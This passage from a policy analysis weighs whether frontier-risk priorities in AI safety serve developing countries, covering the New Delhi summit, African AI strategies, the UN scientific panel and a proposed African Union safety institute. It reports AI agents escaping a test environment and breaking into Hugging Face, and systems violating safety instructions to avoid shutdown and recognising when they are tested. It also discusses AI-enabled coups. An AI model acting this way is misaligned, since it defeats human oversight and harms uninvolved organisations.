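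The commitments are voluntary and require little. Companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods, as Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports. A company could arguably comply by running a benchmark of its choice in Hindi and publishing the score. At the Seoul summit, AI companies had promised to define thresholds of severe risk and to hold back models that crossed them. The New Delhi commitments include no such promises, despite having "frontier" in their name.

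The effect of the commitments on what the companies have delivered is hard to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots, so a new study in 2026 would not prove that the New Delhi promise had any effect. Multilingual evaluation is the better test, but only if people who speak the languages check the scores, as the Kenyan annotators did.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

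A group of research organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February, partly to fill this gap. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many developing countries are unlikely to have safety institutes of their own soon, and that civil society groups close to the users can find risks which laboratory tests miss. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the five projects she announced:

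1. benchmarks for multilingual AI;
2. a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents;
3. work on public procurement, so that governments can use their purchasing power to demand safer systems;
4. evaluation methods suited to the Global South, including a study of effects on the labour market;
5. an evaluation of AI tools for health workers.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what the health project might catch. In some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken would use words that translate literally as "thrown away water". A model that takes them literally could miss an emergency. Neither a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons nor a benchmark translated from English would reveal this failure.

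Aneja promised the five projects within a year, by February 2027. The network is not a government body and cannot make companies hand over models or data. Abhishek Singh, who led the IndiaAI Mission, nonetheless linked the network to the companies' promises and asked how it could help companies keep them. That leaves much of the follow-up to civil society groups. Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

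His centre is now involved in most of India's safety work. It helped found the network, and it held a safety conclave with the IndiaAI Mission in Chennai two months before the summit, according to Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*. Ravindran also sits on the ministry's expert committee. In practice, this university centre may be the closest thing India has to a working safety institute.

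### Did the summit push severe risks aside?

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, calling it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoping they would lead to binding agreements.

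Brakel is right about the outcome, but safety was discussed in a session as well as in the corridors. On the same day as the network's launch, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia joined the heads of the OECD and of the World Bank's digital work for a session on international safety coordination. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the session. Mathias Cormann of the OECD called for shared reporting of AI incidents, which might grow into an international response centre. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, described a new safety network for Southeast Asia and warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for slowing the race towards superintelligence.

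The Indian government later publicised the session in Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), which presents it as a discussion of how developing economies can avoid being "rule-takers". But AI Safety Connect, a group that promotes cooperation on frontier safety, had convened it, and no Indian minister was on the panel. The session ran from 5 to 6 p.m., at the same time as the launch of the Global South Network, so delegates had to choose between discussions of loss of control and of failures in local languages.

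Vaishnaw also wrote a foreword to the International AI Safety Report 2026, the scientific review of risks from advanced AI that Yoshua Bengio chairs, which suggests that India did not want to disown the subject. In his speech at the network's launch, Singh accepted that frontier AI poses risks and credited Bengio's report with identifying them, but said that countries also need tools and benchmarks to address them. His examples were all about languages. So India's government let others raise severe risks at its summit, but used its own influence as host to promote investment, access and multilingual testing.

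Its tone changed somewhat after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, IT ministry sources still saw no reason to slow down, though they said the government was concerned about safety, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). In October, Shrivastava cited the attack as a reason for proper regulation. He also objected to the United States and China settling safety rules between themselves and wanted India and other countries included.

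IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that the next day Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. The paper was still not out on 6 December. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

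## Whether frontier-risk priorities reflect developing countries' concerns

African governments rarely mention frontier risk in their AI policies. They are the only group of developing-country governments whose policies researchers have compared on this point. Lack of capacity probably explains much of this, since most have done little about deployment risk either, so the omission does not show that they consider frontier risk unimportant. When developing countries raised AI safety at the UN in July 2026, they complained mainly about who writes the standards and who holds the evidence.

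Researchers disagree about whether the summits' original focus on frontier risk served developing countries. Both sides base their arguments on the weakness of public institutions, and some researchers have written in support of both.

### What African governments say

For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also collected AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. They read every document in full and coded it by hand, because the collection was too small and varied for automated text analysis. They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific its implementation and enforcement plans were.

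All fourteen strategies got the top rating for development. The safety ratings varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

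Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate safety covers harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance. Structural safety covers the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Almost everything the governments wrote about safety concerned proximate harms, and they rarely discussed structural risks at length.

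This evidence is useful but less precise than the table suggests. The safety ratings combine both kinds of risk, so a reader can't check the main finding against them. The boundary between the two kinds is also unclear. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of technology platforms, which looks structural by Iluobe and Selvan's own definition. They also find that Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, yet they conclude that existing policies seem to give structural risks no attention. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether African governments are unusual, since strategies from Latin America or eastern Europe might be much the same.

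### What the silence means

One explanation is that governments have more urgent problems. Iluobe and Selvan open with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". They accept that scarce resources matter, but doubt that safety is a luxury that can wait, because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening. They also suspect that technology companies influence governments' priorities.

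Their other explanation is more practical. Deepfake victims can complain to a minister, and existing fraud or privacy laws may apply, but a minister who worries about losing control of an American company's model has no obvious bill to propose.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Global Index on Responsible AI found any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in only 11 of 41 African countries, even counting work by universities and civil society. The data end in November 2023, so the number has probably risen. This pattern fits a lack of capacity better than a deliberate choice to put deployment risk ahead of frontier risk, because governments that had made that choice should have been working on deployment risk.

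Missing information is a plausible cause too. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models' dangerous abilities and largely choose what to show governments. Governments outside the small group of official testers see even less of it.

Developing countries have not been entirely silent on frontier risks, either. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which describe severe risks in strong terms. The African Union's continental strategy calls for rules to address the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems". A national strategy mostly covers what a government can do at home, so it is a poor guide to that government's views on foreign laboratories.

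### The case that the agenda is misdirected

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who also sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, criticised safety institutes in Tech Policy Press for concentrating on frontier risks when many of the harms Africans face are deployment risks. She calls frontier risks legitimate concerns. Her examples of deployment risks include an automated welfare system that offers no appeal and a digital identity programme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse.

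According to Orembo, safety rules tend to depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press able to expose failures. A transparency report, for example, changes nothing unless somebody reads it and can sue, fine or embarrass the company.

Orembo also cites machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Suppose a clinic translates its prescription leaflets with a new model that correctly passed its developer's pre-release tests for deceiving testers and for helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The model could still mistranslate the leaflets, because those tests don't measure translation quality.

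A patient then reads that the tablets are insecticide and throws them away. In a well-staffed hospital, a bilingual pharmacist might notice the mistranslation, and a regulator might warn other hospitals. Without either, the same error reaches the next clinic. A nurse who speaks the language might have found it in an afternoon, though no frontier test would have caught it.

Segun and colleagues describe harms that did not require a frontier model. In 2020 Meta's moderation algorithm incorrectly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time, and its moderation also missed hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear that their governments will use facial recognition against opponents.

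The argument shows that frontier tests are insufficient, but they may still be necessary. Some of the harms may also shrink as models improve, whereas help with a cyberattack becomes more dangerous. A more capable model will probably translate "antibiotics" correctly in more languages, but it will not help a welfare claimant who has no right of appeal.

Segun and colleagues do not reject frontier risk. They warn that armed groups could hijack military AI and that coding tools could find weaknesses in poorly protected government websites. They also want an African institute to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

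### What the UN's scientific panel found

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Under the rule used for the summit signatories, 15 members come from developing countries, or 21 if borderline cases are included. That is a much larger share than at Bletchley, although panel members do not represent their governments.

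The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supports part of each side's case. It finds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. It also finds that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, so harms elsewhere are easier to miss.

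On frontier risk, the UN scientific panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Bengio said that science could not rule out AI causing "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

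The panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer resources to limit the damage and recover. This claim about misuse does not establish that loss of control would hit poor countries harder than rich ones.

### The case for taking frontier risk seriously

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, make that wider argument. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six dangers:

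- **Economic decline.** Companies in rich countries could automate work they now send abroad, which would remove the advantage of cheaper labour.
- **Deadlier wars.** Foreign powers that already supply drones to armed groups could supply more autonomous weapons.
- **Lasting authoritarian rule.** Governments could watch and threaten opponents cheaply, using systems less likely than soldiers to disobey.
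- **Manipulation.** Surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer ones.
- **Cultural subordination.** Systems trained mostly on Western material could spread Western norms.
- **Mass death.** A system pursuing the wrong goals could kill very many people, or everyone.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that national rules would offer enough protection. People could reach a banned model through a virtual private network, and the data centres running it might be abroad. They therefore want developing countries to influence these systems while others are still building them.

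The first five dangers depend on specific weaknesses in developing countries, which makes the claim of disproportionate harm plausible. The sixth, human extinction, would kill everyone, so poor countries would not be worse off than rich ones, although it would be especially unjust for their people to die from a technology that others built and profited from.

The paper is also an awkward defence of the summits, because it covers lost jobs, authoritarian rule and cultural dominance, which Britain did not include in frontier risk at Bletchley. A government that accepted all six of the paper's points might ask for a much broader agenda than Britain proposed.

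Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that some developing countries could influence the outcome in four ways. They might host the computers that train advanced models, or supply the workers whose feedback helps to train them. Their developers might adapt powerful open models, and their governments might help to write international rules.

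The computing route looks weak for now. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, but according to the UN panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China, leaving 10% for all other countries.

Diplomacy is more promising because developing countries have influenced negotiations before, for example by arguing that public health should come before drug patents. But that influence could also weaken safety rules. Abungu et al. ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. The New Delhi declaration, which drops the word "risk" and promotes access and growth, suggests this is a real possibility.

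### Seizures of power in countries that import AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to the best AI systems could take over a state. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or inform on the plotters. AI systems that design weapons, run autonomous forces or hack into the army's robots would reduce that need. The group might need to control only part of the military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

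Some people concerned about this danger expect it to appear first in countries that import frontier AI. A developer may obey all of its own country's laws and still leave foreigners with little protection, because those laws were not written for them. A foreign company or government might also back a local faction in return for minerals or political support. The United Fruit Company's role in Guatemala's 1954 coup is a precedent for corporate involvement.

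A president would find it harder to seize power with a model rented from an American company, because the president would not have exclusive access to it and the company could monitor the use or cut it off. The danger is greater if the supplier supports the takeover, or if the plotters can download a strong enough model and remove its safeguards. So far the argument rests on analogy, but it gives importing countries a good reason to care who can withdraw or redirect the systems they depend on.

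### What the Hugging Face break-in changes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, harming an organisation that had not built them and was not running their test. The incident makes it hard to argue that loss of control is only a distant or theoretical concern.

Developers in poorer countries have a direct interest in the security of Hugging Face, which developers use to share AI models. The UN panel notes that downloadable models let countries adapt AI to local needs and keep sensitive data at home. An attack on a major source of these models could affect users everywhere.

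But the incident was not a catastrophe, and it did not affect a poor country in particular. It does not show how likely a much worse event is, or that a ministry in Accra could have prevented this one. It also supports part of Orembo's argument, since the harm depended on both what the agents could do and how an institution had contained them. Any new institute that plans to test agents will need to secure its test environment first.

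### Whether the two agendas compete

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, Brookings, 2025) argues that safety spending supports development. It cites Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA, which became widely used partly because people trusted it. It also cites a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, which cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. Better AI could make such attacks more frequent.

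One of their figures is wrong or badly garbled. They put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of GDP, "or $4.12 billion", but that sum was well under 1% of the continent's output. The Costa Rican case is better evidence, although the attackers did not need frontier AI.

Language testing is a good candidate for sharing testers between the two agendas, a possibility Wiaterek and colleagues do not discuss. A safeguard that fails in Hausa could expose a Hausa speaker to bad advice, and it could also let a criminal anywhere get help by translating a request into Hausa. The same prompts and speakers can test for both risks, much as Kenya's annotators checked tasks about fraud as well as everyday answers.

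Other work is harder to combine. Tests for help with biological weapons need specialist knowledge and strict secrecy, while an audit of a welfare system needs the agency's records and staff to interview people who were denied benefits. A small institute that hires for one will have little money left for the other.

Spending on computing power probably takes more money from both agendas than either takes from the other, as India's AI budget suggests. The two compete more directly for summit time, as the clashing sessions in New Delhi showed.

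The researchers are less divided than their arguments suggest. Abungu, Adan and Wiaterek co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* with others. Their collaboration makes a combined programme easier to imagine, but it also means that a fairly small group has produced much of the published argument on both sides.

### The dispute in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the scientific panel presented its report. Secretary-General António Guterres argued that if countries agreed on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety would spread along with the technology. Orembo objected that countries do not yet agree on what safety is.

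In her account, the safety session concentrated on making national rules compatible. Scientists warned that frontier models could deceive people, and a middle group of countries called for common standards. Most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity:

- Pakistan's delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards.
- South Africa's representative demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries.
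- Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated AI infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about the risks.

Orembo selected these remarks to support her argument, and no other detailed account of them seems to be available. Even in her account, none of the three countries rejected work on frontier risk. Pakistan's complaint would apply equally to a standard for biological weapons tests and to one for credit scoring. Costa Rica's point resembles the panel's finding that the evidence comes mainly from rich countries.

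These interventions show that the governments want a part in deciding which risks should come first, but they do not settle the question. They also show that the governments doubt evidence gathered elsewhere will cover their circumstances. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* page), so African researchers who want their evidence in it have only a few months left.

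### An African Union safety institute

Orembo proposes a regional safety institute that would operate through the African Union. Few of the continent's countries could staff a full institute, so they would pool their experts. Segun and colleagues also want a single institute for Africa, but they do not place it under the African Union. They propose that the Union hold an annual forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, that would report on incidents and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

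It makes sense for African countries to pool their testing. Many African languages are spoken in more than one country, so one good set of Kiswahili or Hausa tests could serve several countries. A continental body would also have more bargaining power with companies than most national offices. The EU's seat in the Network is a precedent for regional membership, so an institute with an African Union mandate could plausibly apply.

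Independence would be harder to secure. Some of the worst deployment risks come from governments, including the surveillance that Segun and colleagues fear in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Both countries belong to the African Union, and an institute that answered to the Union's members might examine a foreign chatbot thoroughly but ignore a member's police cameras. An independent institute could investigate both, but it would have less authority to request records and a weaker claim to a seat in the Network. A compromise would be to give the institute an African Union mandate with a separate board, outside funding and the right to publish without the members' approval.

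The other obstacle is limited access to models and computing power. Companies voluntarily let safety institutes test unreleased models, and an African institute could not compel them to do so. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, according to Segun and colleagues. Neither they nor Orembo estimates what an institute would cost or says who would pay.

The African Union has also been slow with easier steps. Its 2024 strategy called for an annual conference on AI safety and security, and Segun and colleagues were still proposing one in 2025. A sensible start would be for a small team to test downloadable models in the 25 or more African languages for which Segun and colleagues want benchmarks. The team wouldn't need any company's permission, and its results would inform work on both deployment risk and misuse.
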